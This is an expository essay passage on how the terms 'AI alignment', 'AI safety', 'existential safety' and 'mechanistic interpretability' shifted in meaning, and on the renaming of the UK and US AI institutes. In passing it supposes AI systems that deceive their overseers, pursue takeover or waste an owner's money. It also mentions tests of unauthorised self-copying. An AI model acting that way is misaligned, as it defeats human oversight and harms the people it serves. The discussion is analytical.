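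A reader who sees a model called "aligned" may think that someone has shown it to be. Usually the developers mean only that it seems aligned to them. Finding out what goals a model has is a separate problem, which Krueger calls assurance. He thinks it may be much harder than alignment, because developers don't write a model's goals themselves but train it by trial and error, much as one trains a dog with treats. The reader may also take "aligned" to mean completely aligned. No model is, and nobody knows how close a model needs to come.

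Tools and agents also have to meet different standards. A translation app only has to translate what it is given, but an agent that acts for someone without waiting for instructions would have to share that person's values fairly closely, since the person might not be able to take back control after a mistake. A company may have shown something only about the tool and still leave the reader reassured about the agent.

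The fourth conclusion, that the same methods will work on much more capable systems, may be wrong if those systems can trick their overseers or if AI has redesigned them to work quite differently. The last conclusion, that alignment would be enough to prevent catastrophe, may also be wrong, because an aligned AI might serve people who plan a coup or a company that cares about profit but little about people.

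All five errors are in the same direction, but Krueger chose the examples and did not count how often readers make each mistake. The negative word can also mislead people in the opposite direction. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, described language models that gave untruthful or unhelpful answers as "not aligned" with their users. Someone who associates misalignment with AI takeover could find that more alarming than it was meant to be.

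Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, warns that "misalignment" can become "a catch-all explanation for failure" if people infer it from bad outcomes. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did severe harm, someone who judged by results would have to call that system misaligned, although it had done just what people at the time would have wanted.

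So Krueger's point holds best for the claim that a model *is* aligned. That claim probably deserves closer scrutiny, because the people who make it often have a product to sell, and because false reassurance about a dangerous system could do far more harm than a false alarm. Krueger's point is not an argument against vague words in general. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger judges that confusing uses of "AI safety" have not done the wider discussion too much harm.

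### Six problems, or two

People had tried to divide up "alignment" before the 2026 paper. Grietzer, who was drawing on internal writings by Tushita Jha, the first author of that later paper, listed six problems that somebody or other calls "the alignment problem":

1. preventing a takeover by AI agents that develop aims of their own;
2. making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people;
3. making AI good at solving the problems people set it;
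4. protecting people's ability to run their own lives;
5. teaching advanced agents what humans value;
6. getting good long-term results for society as a whole.

Grietzer objects to the word "the" in "the alignment problem". He argues that someone who believes in a single alignment problem will look for the one problem on the list whose solution would also solve the others, and may never defend that choice. His example is a view he associates with researchers at Berkeley in the late 2010s. On this view, an advanced AI agent either has human values or wants to take over, so teaching AI human values (the fifth problem) would be more or less necessary and sufficient for a good future.

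He thinks value learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. People treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends value, and a deceptive AI might understand human values very well without caring about them. One can dispute both arguments, but someone who has already defined alignment as value learning is unlikely to notice that there is anything to dispute.

The proposal to split alignment into "aimability" and "goalcraft" is simpler. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* compares the present word to a subject called "Gud Car Studies", which would put engine designers in the same department as navigation software programmers. An engine works the same way wherever the driver is going. Similarly, the essay argues, methods for pointing an AI at a goal depend very little on the goal. Its author ran Twitter polls in which people split about evenly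 between the two meanings of "alignment". The polls reached only people who happened to see them, but they suggest that the confusion went beyond a few careless writers.

The weak point is the claim that "aimability" and "goalcraft" are independent. Grietzer doubts a very similar assumption in the Berkeley view. Some goals may be easy to instil with one training method and nearly impossible with another, in which case nobody can finish choosing a goal before asking how to instil it. If so, the two terms would be precise names for a division that does not exist. That could be worse than a vague word, because people tend to trust sharp distinctions.

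At least one of the new terms, "aimability", spread beyond its source. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure anything except general ability, mentions the distinction between what an AI can do and how readily people can direct it, but lists it among "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against alignment research. A reader of the original essay responded with a rival pair of terms, "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment. Jha and colleagues, who survey many varieties of alignment, from "thick" to "decolonial", use neither "aimability" nor "goalcraft".

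The six-problem list did influence later work, though mainly through one of the people behind it. Jha and her co-authors describe it as an informal precursor and replace it with their three ideals. Of these, task reliability is plainly the list's third problem and takeover avoidance its first. When the list appeared on a forum, a commenter tried to find the best existing name for each problem. The second already had one, "interpretability", the study of how a model works inside. The commenter found no clear name for the third and wrote "None. AI safety?"

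Interpretability is a useful example for people who want more precise terms. The name tells readers what the work is without replacing the broader term, since according to the same commenter people still count interpretability as alignment work. But the name may be so easy to apply because it describes a kind of research rather than a reason for doing it. An engineer knows whether she is studying a model's internal workings, but it is much harder for her to know whether she is preventing a takeover.

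The three ideals are too new for a fair test. Großmann cited the paper and wrote that it shows that improving one notion of alignment can worsen another, but "argues" would have been more accurate, because little of the paper rests on measurement. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, written for people taking a course, says there is no strict consensus about which name belongs to which idea, then explains how the course uses the words. Jha and colleagues want roughly this from everyone, and it does not require any new term to be widely adopted.

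### The argument for one broad field

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want a broader definition of "AI safety" rather than a narrower one. Under their definition, the Safety Conception, research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. Those harms include extinction, as well as biased hiring software and leaks of private data.

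They know that many people would agree with this definition if asked, but they complain that the same people act on a different one. An organisation may describe AI safety as the prevention of harm, then treat work on bias as something else when it decides whom to invite or fund. They say the field often works as if it were exclusively or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of engineering, since that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

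Their definition does exclude some research, such as work on whether a company's power over the public is legitimate or on how AI might enable new kinds of political representation, unless that work aims to reduce harm. So it passes Sartori's test of what a term does not cover, though not by a wide margin.

They judge a definition by two standards. It should explain why the research that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and it should help to reduce harm. On the first standard, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because it learned from text containing them. A definition that mentions only catastrophe would separate research on problems that share a cause.

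Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two communities with different ways of setting priorities. One funds whatever seems most likely to reduce harm, and advises governments on the same basis. The other considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, so it automatically excludes some useful projects and experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent more harm. They add that two teams might run nearly identical experiments, but the narrower field would admit only the team that talked about future systems.

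They also argue that companies can use a narrow meaning of "safety" for safetywashing, as well as the broad meaning that the treadmill view concentrates on. If "safety" means only the prevention of distant catastrophes, a company can talk about it at length while resisting any rule that would affect what it sells today.

Changing the name would not address this criticism. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their arguments apply to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name.

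Someone who worries about extinction will suspect that it would get less attention in a broadly defined field. Supporters of the broad definition answer that it would get exactly as much as it deserves. They say the community will put work on catastrophe first if that is the best way to reduce harm, but not automatically. They suspect it won't prove to be the best way, so this dispute about a definition is partly about how likely and how preventable catastrophe is.

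The comparison also favours the broad community because Harding and Kirk-Giannini suppose that it ranks projects by merit. A community that does this will naturally do better than one that doesn't. They need to show that a broad definition would make real funders and committees behave this way. They give a reason to doubt it themselves when they say that research on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. In a field that covered every harm, a grant committee might come to favour projects with clear results next year and give catastrophic-risk work less funding than its merits justified.

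A specialty called "existential safety" need not cause other harms to be neglected, just as a specialty for cancer does not lead hospitals to ignore heart disease. That would happen only if a group that studies extinction alone also controlled the money and advice meant for all harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right to object when such a group calls itself "AI safety" and governments consult nobody else, but their case is weaker against a specialty that has its own name and does not claim to speak for the whole field.

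### Shared techniques, separate rooms

Jha and colleagues take seriously the objection that the ideals conflict too rarely to matter. They agree that data filtering may serve both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness with little loss of task reliability, and that outside testing of models can catch several kinds of failure. But they reply that an official who orders outside testing may still get the wrong test. They add that they have not found a good published argument that the ideals are broadly complementary.

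This puts the burden of proof on the other side a little too conveniently. Jha and colleagues have only a handful of examples of conflict, several of them hypothetical, and nobody has counted how many alignment projects help one ideal but harm another. They answer critics who ask for data by saying that the concepts have to be sorted out before anyone can collect it. That is a fair reason for not having data yet. But if only one project in a hundred turned out to involve such a conflict, the extra vocabulary would hardly be worth the trouble.

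A better answer to the objection is that the labels can apply to goals and tests rather than techniques. Refusal training, for example, can be both product safety and catastrophic-risk work. Under the proposal, a company would say what it tested. Counting insulting replies would give it evidence about the product, while asking biologists to try to extract instructions for a pathogen would give it evidence about the risk of a mass killing. A single paper could report both results, and a reader could tell them apart without knowing why the company did the work.

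The same rule would prevent some of the gatekeeping that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. Two teams that ran the same experiment would have to report the same measurement, and neither would gain much by adding a paragraph about superintelligence.

The remaining objection is that a small group with its own name may end up talking mainly to itself. This is a particular risk with names chosen because no company would want them. When a commenter on Grietzer's essay recommended "AI notkilleveryoneism" for the takeover problem, another answered that journalists would take the subject much less seriously under that name, and preferred "AI as an extinction risk". A qualified term is safer, since a researcher who works on "preference alignment" still works on alignment and can attend the same conferences.

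Jha and colleagues defend separate reviewers partly by citing research which found that people who study AI ethics and people who study AI safety mostly cite work from their own field. They take this as a sign of distinct expertise, and say that proposals to unify the two literatures are premature. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, want both kinds of research to appear at the same venues, and want AI companies to abolish the division between "ethics" and "safety" teams.

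The citation pattern doesn't show which of them is right. Reviewers who know a subject will catch technical mistakes that outsiders miss, but they are also likely to share its assumptions, such as that present models have preferences, or that a biased dataset is the main thing wrong with a policing tool. A conference could give each paper two reviewers from its own subarea and one from another, and ask the outsider only whether the paper makes clear what is being aligned and with what.

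## What happened to "AI safety", "alignment" and later terms

Terms like "preference alignment" are too new to judge, but several older names have been around long enough to test both views of renaming. For each, it helps to ask what it first meant, who broadened it and when, and whether it still separates catastrophic-risk work from other work. Most of the answers come from people who were involved, often writing in forum arguments years later, and their recollections sometimes differ.

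### "AI safety"

Krueger says that people who, like him, were worried about extinction broadened the term "AI safety" around 2015. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning, as an example. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office, and a reader can agree with all of it without having any opinion about extinction.

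By Krueger's account, "AI safety" never had a precise stated meaning. In the discussion of his LessWrong post *A note on terminology*, he wrote that everyone in the community had always meant existential safety, but they had picked words that covered far more, and newcomers could only go by the words. Critch remembers it much the same way, although he wrote *ARCHES* with Krueger, so they are not independent witnesses. In his forum comments, Critch lists "AI safety" among "dog-whistley" terms and calls it a "glomarization", after the official reply that neither confirms nor denies something.

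People also tried to fix the problem by distinguishing "short-term safety" from "long-term safety", which included extinction. Krueger thinks neither term worked well. "Short-term safety" grouped research on fairness with research on car crashes, though the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other, and "long-term safety" implied that extinction was a long way off. Critch disliked "long-term" for the same reason, since people put off problems they think are distant. He spent about five years urging others to say "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety", where "x" is short for "existential", and suggested "large scale risk" for audiences who don't know the abbreviation.

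The episode shows a risk in recommending qualified terms, because the qualifier may not describe the property that matters. These researchers cared about the size of the harm, but the adjective they added described its timing.

"AI safety" has since recovered some of its intended meaning. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had recently become more popular than "AI safety" as a name for technical work on existential risk, and was more specific to it. By 2026 he thought "AI safety" had again become shorthand for existential safety, although the *International AI Safety Report* shows that it still covers much else. *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, a page in the beginners' guide AISafety.info, also uses "AI safety" mainly for existential risks, but notes that it can include car accidents and harmful text.

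Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that people define AI safety broadly but apply it narrowly. They distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which determines what they actually apply the word to. If their complaint and Krueger's account are both right, specialists have come to use the term more narrowly without anyone renaming or redefining it. The treadmill view doesn't predict that. But an outsider who knows only the manifest concept, such as a minister, will still take "AI safety" to mean preventing any harm from AI.

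The broad meaning also had a political drawback. Much of the early safety work on language models dealt with racial and gender bias. Krueger says this made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to associate "AI safety" with "wokeness", and so to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction too. He adds that some people therefore rebranded their work as "AI security". The UK's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. Dropping a term because it has begun to sound bad is closer to Pinker's treadmill than to dilution.

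### "AI alignment"

The fullest history of "AI alignment" is a comment in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, another LessWrong discussion. It traces the term to a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, which mentioned "the value alignment problem". Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) picked up the phrase. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Christiano used it in 2016. The term became popular in 2018, when it appeared in the names of Rohin Shah's newsletter in April and the Alignment Forum in July. Russell never used the word consistently and later preferred to talk about "control".

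"AI alignment" appealed to people partly because "AI safety" had broadened to include ethical and security concerns other than extinction. The person who started the discussion had seen Yudkowsky and another member of the community ask people to say "AI alignment", and understood that they wanted to separate extinction from those other concerns. A college teacher disagreed, replying that "AI safety" was far clearer to students who knew nothing about the subject.

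Yudkowsky also objected to the word "safety". He wrote that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up, and that pointing an AI in the right direction should likewise be an ordinary part of building one. That is a good argument, but it makes alignment part of normal engineering, so engineers might be expected to treat it as part of their usual work.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* traces a change in the meaning of "alignment" to work on language models. GPT-3 only predicted how a text would continue. If a user typed "strawberry" and "orange", each with its French translation, and then "apple", GPT-3 would probably supply "pomme". It could translate, but the user had to find a trick to make it do so. Further training taught later models to act as if they wanted to follow instructions. This was close to the older meaning of alignment, because it changed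 what the model was inclined to do more than what it was able to do. But according to Krueger, AI researchers then began to use the word for getting a model to do what people want by any means, so teaching it more would also count as alignment.

It is surprisingly hard to find out when companies began to call their models "aligned". In one forum discussion, somebody recalled that the habit had started with ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and that they had complained about it a lot at the time. Other people then found it in an Anthropic paper from April 2022, in OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT in January 2022, and finally, more than a year before ChatGPT, in OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code.

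Some critics see this as capture by industry. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, complains that researchers who talk about human extinction are really "building a product that people will pay for". The part about building a product fits, since OpenAI would certainly have wanted GPT-3 to follow instructions whatever it called the work.

Two other parts of the capture explanation fit less well. Many of the people who took the word into companies were not outsiders. The history on LessWrong traces nearly every current use of "AI alignment" at least partly to MIRI, including the use at OpenAI, where Jan Leike led an alignment team. Capture also requires a word with prestige. Krueger says that before GPT-3 most AI researchers ignored the alignment problem or thought it silly, so they can't have gained much from borrowing its name. The product meaning was already in use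 by the time ChatGPT made alignment famous.

### Was "alignment" ever precise?

Christiano rejects the idea that "alignment" had a clear meaning until outsiders blurred it. He wrote that the word never meant "AI doesn't kill everyone", and he went through the early definitions to support this.

- Russell meant something like bringing an AI's utility function, the measure of what it tries to achieve, into line with human values.
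- MIRI called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".
- Christiano called his own subject "AI control" until 2017, when Bensinger and MIRI suggested "alignment" as a synonym for the "control problem" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom meant the difficulty that people face in getting an AI they have built to act on their behalf. Christiano's own, more exact version was building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.
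- Yudkowsky used the word for all the research relevant to building very advanced AI so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world".

All four cover more than preventing extinction. A very capable AI that deliberately wasted its owner's savings would fail at least the first three, even if nobody died.

Christiano thinks the fourth definition is "absolutely terrible" because it excludes so little. It covers AI ethics, work on how AI will distribute wealth, and work that makes models more capable, whenever these improve the outcome. He advises people to define the problem they want to work on. Yudkowsky instead defined alignment as whatever really matters, and then had to argue that the technical problems he cared about were the ones that mattered. Christiano adds that anyone who adopts such a definition can't complain of linguistic drift when other people apply the word to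 their own work.

So he blames the community itself, which he says defined terms badly, moved between definitions, and smuggled disputed factual claims into them. He would use "AI safety" for reducing any harm from AI and "AI existential safety" for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. For his own goal he usually prefers a plain description, such as "figuring out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us", with short words like "alignment" and "robustness" for the technical problems relevant to it.

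The person he was answering replied that Bostrom's definition was broad only in its wording. It refers to harm to a project's interests, but the surrounding passage is plainly about existential risk, and by "harm" Bostrom did not mean things like gender bias. Christiano pointed out that Bostrom was also writing only about superintelligence. On a strict reading, then, either nobody can work on the control problem today, or people must assume that their work will apply to superintelligence, which is one of the points in dispute.

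Christiano's opponent conceded that "alignment" had never referred only to existential risk, but argued that people on LessWrong had usually used the word to talk about that risk, and that hardly anyone outside the companies would apply it to making GPT better at understanding and following instructions. Christiano said that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability, but if the model already understands them and training makes it follow them, he would call that alignment. By this test, the training that made GPT-3 usable was at least partly alignment in a sense he had used for years.

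A commenter on *A note on terminology* made the opposite complaint, arguing that "alignment" had been broad from the start and that Christiano had caused the confusion by narrowing it. The commenter quoted Yudkowsky's definition and an older one of Christiano's, which described alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". Christiano answered that MIRI had often used the narrow sense too, and that people had chosen the word to suggest pointing an AI in a direction. The commenter wanted to return to the broad definition, but a defender of that definition wrote on another forum that the argument seemed lost. Specialists therefore narrowed the meaning of "alignment" over much the same years in which companies broadened it.

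Krueger called "AI safety" "a somewhat successful bid for more mainstream acceptance" that had led to dilution and confusion, so the community needed a new term. In his view that term was "alignment", a rebranding of people who had been working on existential safety all along. He did not think the history mattered much. He wanted people to say what technical work they do, and to use "existential safety" for the problem that unites them. He also proposed calling the broadest kind of alignment, getting AI to do what we want, "AI engineering". He said most machine-learning researchers think they do exactly that, and find it ridiculous when safety researchers act as if nobody else cares whether systems work as intended.

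Christiano seems to be right that there is no precise definition to go back to, but the treadmill view can still be true without one. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, "alignment" may have had a broad manifest concept and a narrow operative one. Someone who saw the word on LessWrong in 2016 could be fairly sure that the writer was thinking of very powerful AI, even though the definitions allowed for other things. Someone who saw it in a company's paper in 2022 had neither that context nor an agreed definition to rely on. Outsiders changed the contexts in which the word appeared, and this was enough to change what most readers understood by it.

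With the new word, the field also lost a distinction it already had. According to *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, people at MIRI in the days of "Friendly AI" spoke separately of technical failures, in which an AI does not pursue the goal its makers gave it, and of "Friendliness content", the question of which goal to give it. "Alignment" came to cover both. The people who cared most about the subject replaced two fairly clear terms with a vaguer one before any company was involved.

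### Four narrower names

The term "intent alignment" came out of these arguments. Christiano adopted it after a long exchange with the commenter who defended the broad definition, so that he could keep his narrower meaning without claiming the word "alignment" for it. As Herd and Krueger showed, specialists were using the new term more loosely within a few years. Even in its strict sense, it does not separate catastrophic-risk work from product safety, because a chatbot that tries to help its user is a better product. Krueger warned that a moderate improvement in intent alignment might mainly increase demand for AI. He doubted that even perfect intent alignment would be safe, arguing that the world might end by noon if everybody woke up a million times smarter tomorrow.

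"Existential safety" has kept its meaning so far. A blog post by Critch, which readers were recommending by January 2021, defined it as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses the same definition word for word in its history of the field. A commenter on *Don’t call it AI alignment* called "AGI existential safety" the most popular of the relatively unambiguous terms. But people shorten it to "AI safety", which brings back the old confusion. Companies may also avoid the term. One forum commenter complained that Anthropic wrote about "catastrophic" risks and hardly ever about "existential" ones.

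"AI notkilleveryoneism" has kept its meaning too, because nobody has wanted to use it for anything else. Christiano liked it as a name for one part of existential safety, the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone. Another researcher wanted to rename the Alignment Forum after a more pronounceable version of the term, but the forum kept its name.

OpenAI introduced "superalignment" for the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people, and gave the name to a team it set up in 2023 and dissolved in 2024. hollerith, a pseudonymous Hacker News commenter, later adopted the word for alignment's original concern with extinction, after deciding it was futile to stop people using "alignment" in other ways. Krueger uses it as a heading for the worry that present methods will fail on smarter systems. OpenAI had helped to broaden "alignment", and it also supplied a narrower word for the old meaning,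 though few people seem to have adopted it.

### "Mechanistic interpretability"

The best documented case is "mechanistic interpretability", which began as a name for a method. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how the term acquired four meanings in about four years.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. At the time, machine learning mostly meant classifying images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Researchers increasingly doubted that these methods worked. Olah was studying "circuits", groups of connected parts inside a network that together carry out a task, and he has said more than once that he wanted a name to set this work apart from saliency. This was a good reason for a new name, because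 his method was different and readers in his field could easily have mistaken it for the usual kind.

Saphra and Wiegreffe find that people now use the term for:

1. research that explains a model's behaviour through causal mechanisms inside it;
2. any research that looks inside a model;
3. any research by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject because they feared that AI might threaten humanity's existence;
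4. all research on interpretability.

The first two senses are easy to confuse. For example, a language model might read "ABABA" and predict "B" next. Researchers found parts of such models, which they named induction heads, that search for an earlier "A" and help the model attend to whatever followed it. Showing that these parts help produce the "B" would be an explanation in the first sense. Finding only that some part becomes active whenever the model reads an "A" would belong to the second, because it shows a correlation. Feeding the model different strings and recording its answers would fit neither sense.

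Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal chain from input to output. Most of the early work under the name would fail it. So would the account of induction heads, which doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it arrives at "B".

The term moved from the first sense to the second without help from outsiders. In 2021, Olah and several colleagues, who had moved to Anthropic, explicitly defined the subject as reverse engineering a model's computations, much as a programmer might turn a finished program back into readable source code. They did not specify which methods counted. Saphra and Wiegreffe think some drift was perhaps inevitable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts.

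The third sense appeared when the same researchers turned from images to language. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses of the insides of language models since 2016 and running a popular workshop on them since 2018. The newcomers mostly shared their results on blogs and forums, and often didn't know the older work. Their work was new for images, but for language it directly continued the NLP research, so it became difficult to say what made it "mechanistic". In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, avoided a strict definition and said that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper to which he credited the technique. Members of the community later adopted a form of saliency, which Olah had coined the name to exclude.

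NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. Then many of them began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability, which produced the fourth sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe openly describe why the name was attractive. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. A Cornell professor remarked that it was the topic that most excited people about to start a doctorate. Student societies at elite universities discussed it over free food. An NLP researcher who did the same work under the older name could have a harder time finding students and money.

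This is capture by the usual definition, since people applied a respected term to work they would have done anyway. It is also the clearest evidence in any of these histories that prestige attracts new users to a name. But the new users were academics, not companies selling something, and many had been doing such work before the name existed. They had at least as good a claim to the name as the people who made it famous. They also did more than benefit from its reputation. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with making interpretability popular, and welcome signs that the two groups are beginning to share speakers and scientific interests.

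Their account has limits. Both have published in the older NLP tradition, so they belong to one side of the dispute, although they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda. They sort researchers into communities by background and professional networks, which readers can't easily check, and they give examples of each meaning without counting how often people use it. Still, they quote definitions and public statements from the years in question, whereas most of the evidence about "alignment" comes from people's later recollections.

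By late 2026 the two communities had moved closer together and used the term more similarly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey that Saphra helped to write, describes mechanistic interpretability as the approach within interpretability that studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. It covers saliency methods and behavioural tests under separate headings, which rules out the fourth sense. The survey's scope is still broad, including how models change during training, which training data influenced them, and attempts to have models explain themselves.

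Barez and colleagues write that scattered research communities increasingly converged under the name as interest grew. They also say that much earlier work, some of it from the 1980s, can now count as part of the field's history, though the people who did it had never heard the term. Counting earlier work this way at least gives credit to NLP researchers, who were annoyed in 2024 that others overlooked their past work. Some of the argument has moved to standards of evidence. In 2025 and 2026, workshop organisers and researchers asked for claims about models that others can reproduce or prove false.

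Even with this fairly stable meaning, the term does not single out work on catastrophic risk. Many people study the insides of models because they worry about catastrophe, but others do it out of curiosity or to improve a product. Barez and colleagues put "for AI Safety" in their subtitle, but they treat whether understanding how models work makes them safer as an open question.

### Counting the cases

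| Name | First meaning | Who broadened it, and when | Does it still separate catastrophic-risk work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Literally, preventing harm from AI; its early advocates meant extinction | Its own advocates, from about 2015 | Among many specialists, but not for outsiders |
| AI alignment | Several meanings from 2014, all broader than preventing extinction | Company researchers, by 2021 | No |
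| Intent alignment | An AI trying to do what its operators want | Specialists, within a few years | No, and nobody designed it to |
| Existential safety | Preventing harms at least as grave as extinction | Nobody so far | Yes |
| AI notkilleveryoneism | Preventing AI from killing everyone | Nobody | Yes |
| Superalignment | Aligning AI much smarter than people | Nobody so far | Mostly, where people still use it |
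| Mechanistic interpretability | Explaining a network through the mechanisms inside it | Its first users from 2021, then NLP researchers by 2024 | No, and nobody designed it to |

None of the seven names is a clear case of capture by industry. "AI alignment" comes closest because companies spread the product meaning, but its definitions were already loose and some of the people responsible came from the field itself. Three other names were broadened mainly by their own advocates or other specialists. This was deliberate for "AI safety", if Krueger is right, and careless for "intent alignment". The first users of "mechanistic interpretability" began broadening it, and academics from a neighbouring field finished the process.

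The remaining three names kept their meaning, probably because few people adopted them. "Existential safety" is the most debatable case, because academics use it in books and papers. It is therefore less obscure than "notkilleveryoneism", and someone who favours renaming could fairly call it a modest success. But it is still much less common than "AI safety", and its meaning has not yet been tested by the kind of popularity that "alignment" gained.

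The popular names broadened and the unpopular ones did not, but this is weaker evidence for the treadmill view than it looks. People remember the names that became widely used, and they write histories of the ones that annoyed them. In 2002, twelve years before Russell's essay, Shapiro and Shachter presented a conference paper on "value alignment". The paper had only 18 citations when someone mentioned it on LessWrong, and nobody counts its term as a name that kept its meaning, because hardly anyone knows about it. A popular name that kept its meaning would also be easy to miss, since no one would have had reason to complain about it. A fairer test would track every name that researchers proposed in a given year, such as 2015.

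## Government names and legal definitions

Nobody was in charge of those seven names, but governments have more control over words because they can rename their own institutes and write definitions that courts will enforce. Since 2025, Britain and the United States have removed "safety" from the names of their national AI institutes, and three American states have written exact numbers into their legal definitions of "catastrophic risk".

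### The warning about "woke AI"

In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, reported an anonymous attendee's worry that the term had begun to group political disputes, such as what a chatbot may say, with threats that hardly anyone disputes, such as bioweapons. The attendee worried that conservatives might therefore come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, reacted in a similar way in the same article, calling the mixing of terms "totally absurd" and saying that it helped people obsessed with diversity.

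Two people who worry about extinction from AI wanted separate names for separate problems. Yudkowsky thought that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly were different projects. He also guessed that people who work on bias were broadening every word for the first project in order to kill it. He offered no evidence for this accusation of capture, which he made against academic rivals, not companies. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on existential risks, advised people to name the particular problem they meant, such as deepfakes. He guessed that "safety" had become as broad as it would get and that people would soon start "using other adjectives".

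Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history. She said that academics and company "trust and safety" teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British institute had tried to narrow it in 2023. If so, "AI safety" never broadened, and the catastrophic-risk researchers were trying to change its meaning. But Albergotti writes that people who studied bias and surveillance had, until recently, seen themselves as working in separate fields. Nelson may be right about how technology companies used "safety", and Krueger and Critch about how the people they knew used "AI safety".

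### "Security" in Britain

Aguirre's guess came true within a year. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study AI-made weapons and the possible loss of control of a superintelligent AI, with some attention to misinformation and bias, according to Meyer (2025). On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would still focus on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

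All of those examples involve people misusing AI. The institute had not also dropped loss of control, though a reader could reasonably have concluded that it had, because the announcement did not mention it. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves". He also wrote that his department would continue the work on bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

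The institute's later work fits the letter better than it fits the announcement. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment. These projects show that the institute kept studying loss of control after it dropped "safety" from its name. But both probably began before the renaming, so they can't show how the new name will affect the institute's choices in the long run.

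Many outsiders got a different impression. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the institute would now work on countering "AI cyber threats". Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* expected it to focus on cybersecurity and crime. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, saw the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses.

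The trade press had some excuse, because "AI security" already had a meaning. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts generally agree it means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking, stolen data and tampering with what a model learns. Few of the risks in the announcement fit that description. The government applied a fairly exact term to bioweapons, fraud and abusive images, which is the kind of stretching that Sartori complained about. The new name also does not separate catastrophic-risk work from everything else. The institute stopped working on bias, but on the same day it gained a team for criminal misuse, which includes crimes such as fraud that are mostly not catastrophic.

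### "Standards and innovation" in America

On 3 June 2025, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Albergotti, its old mandate had ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still evaluate models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems and defend American companies against what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation.

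Unlike the British announcement, the statement has no list of abandoned subjects. It omits bias, privacy, jobs and loss of control without comment. Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system in the way that catastrophic-risk researchers fear, so an official who took the word "demonstrable" strictly could leave out loss of control altogether.

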